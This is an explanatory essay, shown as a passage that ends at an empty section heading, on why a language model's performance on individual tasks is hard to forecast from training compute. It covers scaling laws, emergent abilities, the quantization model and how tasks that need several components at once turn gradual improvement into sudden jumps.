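# Predicting which tasks an AI model will solve from its training compute when the tasks' components are unknown

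## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. How well it predicts text depends in a regular way on how much computation the training uses, so developers can often forecast this before training starts. It is much harder to forecast whether the finished model will fix a particular bug or prove a particular lemma. The computer scientist Boaz Barak described this difficulty in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. Someone who can forecast exactly the loss (the error in predicting text) of a model trained with a given number of operations may still be unable to tell which tasks it will solve, beyond those that a model trained with a tenth of the operations already solves.

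The reason is that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get several things right, often in sequence, and one error can throw off everything after it. A forecaster who knew the parts, and how each improves with computation, could combine them to forecast performance on the whole task. But often nobody knows the parts, "especially not before we solve the task", as Barak puts it. The claim is therefore about what forecasters know. A model's success on a hard problem might depend on its training as regularly as its loss does and still surprise everyone, because nobody could write down the steps beforehand. The claim is also qualified by a "may", and it has little force for tasks whose parts anyone can list.

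A model could realistically be trained with ten times the compute of its predecessor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. A developer who has tested the current model thoroughly knows roughly what it can do, but still has to predict what the next one will add.

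### Terms

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits text into.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training uses, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens | 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens take about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
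| Loss | The average, over text kept out of training, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token | Probability ½ on every correct token gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 |
| Downstream task | A task on which people test a model, as distinct from the next-token prediction it learned in training | Working out 347 + 585 |
| Pass rate | The share of independent attempts at a task that succeed | 8 correct answers in 100 attempts at 347 + 585 is a pass rate of 8% |
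| Component | A simpler ability or step that a task requires | Adding 7 and 5 and carrying the 1 |
| Decomposition | A list of a task's components, with a rule for how success on them combines into success on the task | Three column sums with their carries, all of which must be right |

Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential.

Addition is an easy example because schoolchildren learn how to decompose it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses a harder one in an explainer on emergent abilities. In a RAND Corporation experiment, groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological weapons. The model did not seem to help. CSET asks whether anyone could have used some easily measured, gradually improving quantity to predict the scale at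 which a future model would start to help significantly. Such a quantity may exist, but CSET says developing it "would not be straightforward", so the last two rows of the table stay blank for a task of this kind.

### From compute to loss

The part of the forecast that works is a fitted formula, which researchers call a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They modelled the final loss as

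L = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still incur. Text is not fully predictable, even for a perfect reader, and E should correspond to that residue, the entropy of natural language. The second term is the penalty for having only P parameters. The third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text with a finite number of steps. A, B, a and b are positive constants that come out of the fit, so both penalties shrink as P and D grow, and E stays where it is.

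The constants need some care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Rounding explained part of the misfit. The rest came from the fitting procedure, which had stopped too early, as Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed. The corrected fit is

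L = 1.8172 + 482.01/P^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Now multiply the compute by ten. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best use of extra compute is to raise parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Since compute is about 6PD, each grows by √10, or 3.16 times, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss becomes

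1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0494 = 1.921

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.053. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. That looks small, but it removes a third of the loss above the floor E. The formula has no term that refers to a task, so it cannot predict whether the model with 221 billion parameters can prove a theorem that the model with 70 billion could not.

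The predicted losses are less precise than their three decimal places suggest. With Hoffmann and colleagues' own constants, at full precision, the same two models have predicted losses of 1.921 and 1.854. The two fits differ on Chinchilla's loss by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would lower it. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E alone. Constants from another laboratory's paper are good for showing how the law works but rather poor for forecasting, so developers who need a forecast fit the curve to their own small runs, holding the training method fixed.

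The best-known success of this approach is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then fitted a simpler law with compute as the only variable, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where c is again a floor. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. GPT-4's final loss, measured on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data, fell on the extrapolated curve.

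Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, and it plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. A later forecast by the Marin team is easier to inspect because the team releases its scaling experiments openly. It registered a prediction of the loss for a run of 10²³ FLOP (25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens) from runs that used 300 times less compute. Marin's *About Delphi* reports an error of under 0.2%. For a loss near 2, that is under 0.004, less than a tenth of the drop in the worked example. Barak's claim assumes that loss can be forecast accurately, which is close to true in current practice, at least where the developer controls the recipe.

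OpenAI also predicted some coding scores in advance, but acknowledged in the same report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

### Three forecasts that people confuse

"Performance is predictable" can refer to the average score over many tests, the score curve of one benchmark, or whether a model will solve a particular task. Evidence that one of these is predictable is often mistaken for evidence that another is.

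Forecasts are most accurate for scores averaged over many tasks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested such forecasts on existing models. It withheld the larger models' results, fitted an S-shaped curve to the smaller models' results and compared the extrapolation with the withheld results. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions of aggregate scores were off by 6 percentage points on average. The smaller models had to have made some progress already, because a curve fitted only to scores near the floor gave little information about larger models' scores.

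Scores on single benchmarks are more erratic than averages across many. In Epoch AI's data, more than half of the individual tests in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200, had prediction errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that averages follow smooth curves, while some individual tests improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse as models grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a count by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tests scaled reliably. This literature usually calls each such test a "task", though it may contain hundreds of questions and its score is an average over them.

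Barak's claim is about individual tasks, so even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not settle it. Suppose the current model solves 40 of a benchmark's 100 problems, and a forecaster correctly predicts that the next model will solve 50. If the next model still solves the original 40, the ten new ones could be any ten of the other 60, which allows about 75 billion combinations. The next model might also solve 15 new problems and fail five that the current model solves, since OpenAI observed in its coding tests that performance on an individual problem occasionally worsens with scale. The total may be enough for a buyer comparing two products, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the next model can break into a particular kind of network.

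### How the question entered the research agenda

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, drew this contrast before Barak wrote. It argued that large models have a predictable loss but specific abilities that nobody can predict. Its clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's model family of 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, guessing gives 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on it, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

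Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's overall performance to predicting climate, and predicting its performance on one task to predicting weather. Seasonal averages are steadier than any single day. Similarly, one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. The comparison helps explain how both can happen together, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict which task will change next, and they say it is not clear when or why the jumps happen. They also note that scaling laws lower the risk of investing in a larger model, so developers keep building them, but can't use those laws to predict harmful abilities that smaller models lack.

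Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave these jumps their standard name. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near the level of guessing up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above it. The paper listed thresholds for about two dozen abilities. For three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3, the threshold is 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which corresponds to the 13-billion-parameter model. By Ganguli and colleagues' figures, that model still got 92% of its three-digit additions wrong, so the threshold marks where performance first rises above guessing, well before the model can do the task reliably. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP for a similar jump in arithmetic. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that an ability's threshold is not fixed and can change with,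 for example, the quality of the training data.

Experts can misdiagnose why a model fails a task. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, trained with around 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance with one-shot prompting (one worked example). GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it scored above chance without that change.

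As CSET points out, the one-line definition of an emergent ability includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though both matter to the argument around it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the definition, while noting a dispute over whether the suddenness comes from the choice of metric. The definition's weakness for forecasting is that nobody can call an ability emergent until someone has tested both the small models and the large one. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, forty times the highest threshold in Wei and colleagues' list, and the list doesn't help predict which abilities will appear at 10²⁷ FLOP.

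Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) pose the difficulty as a research problem in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. They start from earlier work showing that an ability composed of several skills can look emergent even when each skill improves smoothly. If a valid decomposition of the ability is known and its component skills follow predictable curves, progress on the ability is predictable too. Citing Barak, they argue that an accurate decomposition is unlikely to be available for several abilities of interest. They ask how researchers could discover and check decompositions, and whether an approximate one would be good enough to predict the scale at which a model learns the whole ability. The last question may matter most in practice, since experts can often offer only a rough list of steps.

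Anwar and colleagues also ask how far a forecast for a single task should reach. Two of the studies they review tested their curves only up to twice the scale used for fitting. They mention a stricter standard from elsewhere in science, that a power law is useful only if it extrapolates across a factor of at least a hundred. Barak's tenfold step lies between the two. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge and disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

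## What an average loss hides about single tasks

The loss that a scaling law predicts is an average over every kind of text in the held-out set, from recipes and court judgments to Python code and sums. If a share w₁ of the tokens belongs to the first kind of text, and the model's mean loss on those tokens is L₁, and so on, then

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

where the shares add up to 1. Many combinations of terms give the same total. One model can be better at code and worse at recipes than another with the same L. The rarer a kind of text is, the further its own loss can move before the total shows it.

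Suppose that one token in a million depends on a particular skill, such as finding the last digit of a certain kind of sum. A model without the skill can only guess among ten digits, so its loss on those tokens is ln 10, or about 2.3, while a model that has mastered the skill has a loss of 0 there. Mastering the skill therefore lowers the average loss by 2.3 × 0.000001, or 0.0000023. A forecast of the average loss that was off by 0.001 would be very good by current standards, but its error would be over 400 times larger than the skill's whole effect. For the skill to change the average by 0.001, about one token in 2,300 would have to depend on it.

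Two models whose losses differ by no more than 0.001 could therefore differ in hundreds of such skills. Learning 23,000 of them would lower the loss by 0.053, the drop in the Chinchilla example, but small improvements on common text could lower it by the same amount without the model learning any of them.

So far this is only arithmetic. We need evidence from real models to know whether they learn rare skills in this all-or-nothing way, and there is a theory about it.

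### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a smooth loss curve is the sum of a great many small jumps. They assume that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. They call these units quanta. Some quanta help more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. The last assumption is that usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum on the list helps with a share of tokens

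p_k ∝ 1/k^(1+α)

for some positive α. A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays the higher loss on every token that needs a later one. If each quantum lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, the loss above the floor E is proportional to the sum of p_k over all k greater than n. An integral approximates that sum well, and gives

L(n) − E ∝ 1/n^α

If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size P, and the result has the same form as the parameter term in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. A similar argument applies to data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, rarer quanta need more text, and the loss falls as a power of the amount of text, with exponent α/(1+α).

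Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. A model with ten times the parameters has ten times as many quanta, so nine tenths of its skills are new, but at that α its loss above the floor is only 17% lower. A skill that decides one token in a million would be roughly the 33,000th on the list. Given the number of parameters that each quantum takes up, the theory predicts how large a model must be to learn the 33,000th, but it doesn't identify which skill that is.

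Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast a future ability if they could estimate how often the skill would help predict the training text. That seems right within their model, but a forecaster would have to know a lot to make that estimate.

The derivation treats skills, or quanta, as independent in two ways. It assumes that each token relies on at most one quantum, so the loss splits into separate contributions. This assumption doesn't cover tasks that need several skills together. The derivation also assumes that learning one quantum makes no other quantum easier to learn, so the order in which a model learns them depends only on their frequency. Michaud and colleagues thought that a hierarchy, in which some quanta depend on others, might make more sense. They considered their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

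### An artificial task where the forecast works

To check the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a task that satisfies their assumptions. In a sparse parity problem, a network receives a string of zeros and ones and must work out whether the number of ones at a few fixed positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. The multitask version contains many such problems, each with its own positions, and a label on every string shows which problem to solve. Some labels are common and others rare, following a power law. Small networks went abruptly from failing to solving each of 500 such problems, roughly starting with the most common, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law.

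Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, used the same task to predict when each skill would appear. Their main experiments had five skills, each of which depended on three positions out of 32. They defined the strength of a skill as the correlation between the network's output and the right answer, scaled here so that 1 means mastery. In their simplified model, the strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for the two layers of a network. Each number speeds up the growth of the other, so the product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at 1:

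R_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−c·p_k·T))

Here T is training time, R_k(0) is the strength at the start, p_k is the skill's frequency, and c is a constant that includes the learning rate. Frequency and time appear only as a product, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn from the same starting strength. With the frequencies in this experiment (α = 0.6), the second skill should take about three times as long to appear as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long.

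The simplified model has the skills built in, whereas a real network is slower because it has to learn which positions matter. Nam and colleagues measured this delay by training a network on one skill alone, and found that multiplying the exponent by 1/22 made the simplified model fit the network's learning curve. They then used the same factor to predict the curves of all five skills in a network that learned them together. The skills appeared at about the predicted times, but the network took longer than predicted to perfect each one.

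They did the same for the amount of data, with a constant of 800 examples per skill, and for network size, with a constant of four hidden neurons per skill. The results for network size varied the most from run to run, because some networks used their few neurons on a rarer skill before a more common one. The times at which skills appeared in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also followed the predicted power law.

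This forecasts when abilities will appear, using very little calibration. But Nam and colleagues knew exactly what each skill was and how often it occurred, because they had written the task. The skills were also equally hard, so a delay measured on one applied to the rest. Someone forecasting when a model will find a certain kind of software bug has none of these advantages. Ordinary training text has no labels showing which tokens exercise the skill, and counting them would require defining the skill first. The single constant is also unlikely to carry over from adding numbers to finding bugs. Nam and colleagues add that their model cannot represent complex interactions among skills.

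### Tests on real language models

The evidence from ordinary text is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single quantum. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. That could mean several quanta help predict the same token, or that learning doesn't happen in discrete units. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may have been noise.

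"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the smallest model's parameters in training. If the groups were quanta, their sizes should have followed a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

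Three years later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, with over 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and recorded the point at which most of the drop occurred. The drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in timing. Wang and colleagues could use the measured times and one average shape for all tokens to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell. The same token's loss also dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, which makes noise a less likely explanation for the drops.

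Models learned books and general web text early, then mathematics, with code last on average. Rare tokens came later than common ones, and so did tokens that require a long stretch of preceding text.

Still, a single S-shaped curve captures only the largest drop in loss for each token, so these fits can't rule out the several smaller improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw. Knowing when each token is learned is enough to recover the total loss, but the total gives only the rate of learning at each stage, not which tokens are learned. And predicting even a token that a model learns late is a much smaller task than one such as repairing a program.

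Splitting the loss by token may not be enough to expose a skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small transformer on three-digit addition and grouped the output digits by how their losses changed during training. The groups separated the digit positions fairly well but did not isolate carrying, the step in which a 1 passes to the next column. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When the researchers also split each token's loss change by the directions in which the network's parameters had moved, the best group was 97% carries. Carrying had improved suddenly, but the losses on individual digits had hidden this. The method needs frequent snapshots of the network during training, and the researchers have tried it only on small models, the larger of which had 40 million parameters.

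The assumption that frequency alone sets the order of learning has held up less well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with published scaling laws and finds that it predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) also account for how hard a skill is to learn given the skills the model already has. For instance, the eighth power should be easier to learn for a network that can already square a number. In their version, a model first learns the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to remaining difficulty.

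They tested this on logic problems in which some skills build on others. When the advanced skills were only slightly more common than the basic ones, the networks learned the basic ones first. When the advanced skills were five times as common, the networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct route that didn't use the basic skills. The skills were the same in both cases, so a forecaster with a complete list of them could still get the order wrong.

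Models may learn tasks in a more regular order than this suggests. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural or translating and then capitalising, through the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. It recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, even those trained on different mixtures of text, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a task that combined simpler ones no earlier than its components. In 19 they learned it before one component, and in three before both.

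A stable order would be useful to a forecaster, since the order in which one model learns tasks gives some evidence about the order in the next. However, the agreement between models weakened considerably when each was measured against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy. The order also covers only tasks that somebody thought to test and that small models can learn.

Despite these problems, researchers use the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a network design that can express more kinds of computation might have a better scaling law.

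### Models with equal loss and different abilities

If averaging were the only difficulty, a sufficiently detailed breakdown of the loss would solve it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found a further difficulty. They trained models on artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they knew the lowest possible loss. The models learned to fill in missing words until they came close to that minimum. Liu and colleagues then tested what the models had learned about the text, in many cases by training a simple classifier on their internal activity. In one experiment, the classifier had to identify hidden grammatical categories in the sentences:

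| Model | Loss (minimum 3.196) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same architecture and 235 million parameters. Adversarial training added an objective designed to reduce performance on later tasks without changing the loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal activity consists only of the list of correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but the worst accuracy on both tasks.

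Less contrived changes had similar effects. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training, after reaching the minimum loss, drifts towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. In their experiments, flatter models did better on the later tasks.

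Models this close to the minimum loss make nearly the same predictions everywhere, so breaking down their loss by type of text would reveal little. They differ in how easily further training can use what they have learned. This difference matters less to someone who only prompts a model, since prompting uses only the model's predictions. Models of real text are also much further from their minimum loss. The experiments prove that models with equal loss can perform differently, but provide little evidence of how large that difference is for typical language models.

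*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives examples from ordinary text too. It compares models within groups that share the same model type, size and amount of training data, and differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. Some models had similar losses but different downstream results, and in some groups a model with a lower loss did worse downstream.

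*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) trained Meta's Llama 2 7B further in another language, with or without some English text mixed in. Leaving out the English made no difference to the average loss on held-out text but hurt performance on downstream tasks. Without English, the loss on the answers to Basque tests also jumped early in training, a change that the average loss did not show.

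Other researchers trust loss more. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the relation between pretraining loss and downstream loss depends mainly on the training data. Model size, tokenizer, training settings and even large differences in architecture generally had little influence. *Small-Scale Experiments* builds on this result and assumes that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, including abilities nobody could have listed beforehand.

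The two sets of findings are compatible if the relation holds as a trend and individual models scatter around it. The trend may be good enough for comparing two ways of training a model on the same data, but it is less useful for predicting what a model more capable than any existing one can do. If the best existing model has a loss of 1.974 and a developer plans one with a loss of 1.921 on the same data, the developer has no model with that loss to examine, even if equal loss always meant equal abilities.

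## How needing several components at once turns gradual improvement into a jump

A model with a slightly lower loss is probably slightly better at many small things. Some tasks need dozens of those things to go right in a single attempt, so slight improvements can add up to a large change in the pass rate.

Suppose that a task has k components, that a model succeeds at each with probability p, and that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. If the task needs all k, then

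pass rate = p × p × … × p = pᵏ

Suppose that a task needs k = 50 components and that, purely for illustration, ten times the compute divides the error on each component by √10, or about 3.2. An error of 10% then falls to 3.2%, and the pass rate rises from 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, to 0.968⁵⁰, about 20%.

| Relative compute | Error per component | Pass rate, k = 1 | Pass rate, k = 5 | Pass rate, k = 50 |
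|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6% | 68% | 15% | 0.0000006% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 97% | 85% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.32% | 99.7% | 98% | 85% |

The smallest model gets 68% of single components right but would pass the 50-component task only about six times in a billion attempts. A thousand attempts would almost certainly all fail. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why a long chain of steps can look impossible for a model that is moderately good at each step.

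Taking logarithms gives ln(pass rate) = k × ln p. If each component is a single token, −ln p is the model's loss on it, so the logarithm of the pass rate rises in a straight line as that loss falls. The jump appears when someone plots the pass rate itself instead of its logarithm, or runs too few tests to catch rare successes.

The position of the jump depends on k, the number of components. For large k, the pass rate reaches one half when the error per component is about 0.69/k, which is 1.4% for 50 components. If the task had 100 components instead of 50, the pass rate at an error of 3.2% per component would be 4% rather than 20%.

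### Jumps that disappear with a different score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this formula to challenge many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had listed. They argued that a model family's error per token can fall smoothly while the score jumps, because the score requires every token to be right. The jump can look even sharper because a test with N questions can't register an accuracy between zero and 1/N, and because researchers often have few large models to plot.

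"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two 2-digit numbers and adding two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as pᵏ predicts, where p is the chance of getting each token right and k is the number of tokens.

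Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two metrics accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand. One was exact string match, and the other gives a model 1 if it assigns its highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question and 0 otherwise. The multiple-choice score can jump even when a task has only one component, because a small shift in probability can change which option the model ranks first. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the right option.

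In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) question whether the softer scores measure the same ability. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, its answer is only one token off by edit distance but 7,000 away from the correct sum. They also point out that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, show jumps even with partial credit. Du and colleagues found that jumps on two multiple-choice exams remained when performance was measured with the Brier score. The smooth curves in the arithmetic experiment also come from only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they can't rule out a jump in that gap.

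Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues discuss in an updated version of their survey, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the metric. They trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size on counting and addition tasks, changing only the random seed. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but any single run could land in either group, so a forecaster who knew the share exactly still couldn't know whether the one expensive run would succeed.

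Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported jumps come from researchers' choices. They expressly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, though their title might suggest it. They also acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent.

### Barak's reply

Barak accepted most of this in his post on Windows on Theory, but disagreed that every sudden jump in performance is therefore a mirage. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, but jump heights can only help predict when the athlete will clear the hurdle if we know how high it is.

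Schaeffer and colleagues knew how many components a model had to get right, because they knew the correct answer and how many digits it had. For many real tasks, nobody knows the components beforehand.

Jason Wei told Quanta Magazine that getting the right answer is what matters for abilities like arithmetic. For example, a payroll program that gets four out of five digits right still produces the wrong amount.

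A score that gives partial credit, such as edit distance, may not determine the pass rate. Suppose two models each get an average of one digit wrong in a five-digit answer, so they have the same average edit distance. The first makes its errors independently, with a 20% chance of error on each digit, so it gets 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its answers completely right. The second gets every digit wrong in a fifth of its answers and makes no errors in the rest, so 80% of its answers are completely right.

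### When one component comes late

So far every component has improved at the same rate. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which one lagged behind. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw simple figures with three properties: shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training set included every shape, color and size, but only some of the eight combinations. They asked the models for a small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two properties.

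The researchers trained separate classifiers for shape, colour and size, and scored each drawing by multiplying the probabilities they gave to the requested properties. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but it kept using red, the more common colour. It learned to draw blue versions of some new combinations around the 20th pass, and small blue triangles around the 40th. The product jumped at that point, while a score that added the probabilities had risen smoothly.

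Multiplying the scores accounts for part of the jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But the images changed too, and the separate scores show that colour was holding the model back. A forecaster who averaged progress over the three properties would have expected small blue triangles too early. The colour score was the best guide, because a model can't do a task that needs several components until it has learned the last of them.

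Okawa and colleagues also worked out how long that wait might be. If a model has a fixed chance q of learning each ability in a training step, learns the abilities independently and never forgets them, the chance that it has all n after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)ⁿ

With q = 1%, a model has an even chance of knowing one ability after about 69 steps, all of 10 after about 269, and all of 100 after about 495. The number of steps needed grows slowly with the number of abilities n, in proportion to the logarithm of n when n is large. This result assumes that a model never fails at an ability once it has learned it. In the earlier table, models keep making some errors on every component, so longer tasks are much harder.

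A test on photographs of faces that varied in gender, smiling and hair colour partly reproduced the order of learning. The model learned one new combination before it had learned the training combinations, and Okawa and colleagues attribute this to a gender imbalance in the data. They warn against applying their results directly to large models.

### Combinations of skills in language

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to derive the growth of combined abilities from scaling laws, without having to list the skills. They make three main assumptions:

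- Understanding a short piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very long list.
- Multiple-choice questions about the text can reveal what a model has misunderstood, and its average loss on them closely tracks its excess loss, the part of its loss above the floor E.
- Excess loss follows a scaling law. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, it falls by about half.

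A model's errors could still be concentrated on texts that need the same few skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to limit how concentrated they can be. Because each text's skills are drawn at random, even in the worst case the failures must involve many different skills, and most skills can have only a modest share of their texts among the failures.

The argument extends from single skills to pairs by joining texts two at a time. If a model makes mistakes on one text in ten, it makes mistakes on at most two in ten joined texts. If a tenfold scale-up then halves the model's errors, it fails on at most one joined text in ten. The joined texts can be treated as random collections of skill pairs, so the guarantee that held for single skills before the scale-up now holds for pairs. A second tenfold scale-up gives the same guarantee for groups of four skills, and a third for groups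 of eight. The pᵏ formula gives nearly the same answer when errors are small, because halving the error on each skill makes a pair about as reliable as one skill was before.

"Tenfold" here means ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which together take about a hundred times the training compute, so this step is much bigger than the one in Barak's claim.

The theory explains how a model could combine skills in ways it has never seen. Ten thousand skills form about 10¹⁶ ordered 4-tuples, far more than a training set of 10¹³ tokens could contain. But the theory's guarantee covers most combinations without identifying them, so a forecaster can't use it to determine whether a model can combine four particular skills. The guarantee also applies only to text like the training data, and forecasters can't use it to predict how fast the loss will fall within a subject such as mathematics.

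Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't predict a sudden jump, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) does predict one, because it makes a different assumption about what a model needs to combine skills. In its model, two skills become linked once they have appeared together often enough in training, provided the model has learned the prerequisites of both. A model that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. As training data grows, small groups of linked skills suddenly merge into one large network, and most combinations become possible at about the same scale. Both theories use graphs of skills and texts, so their disagreement is about how real models combine skills.

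### Tests of combined skills

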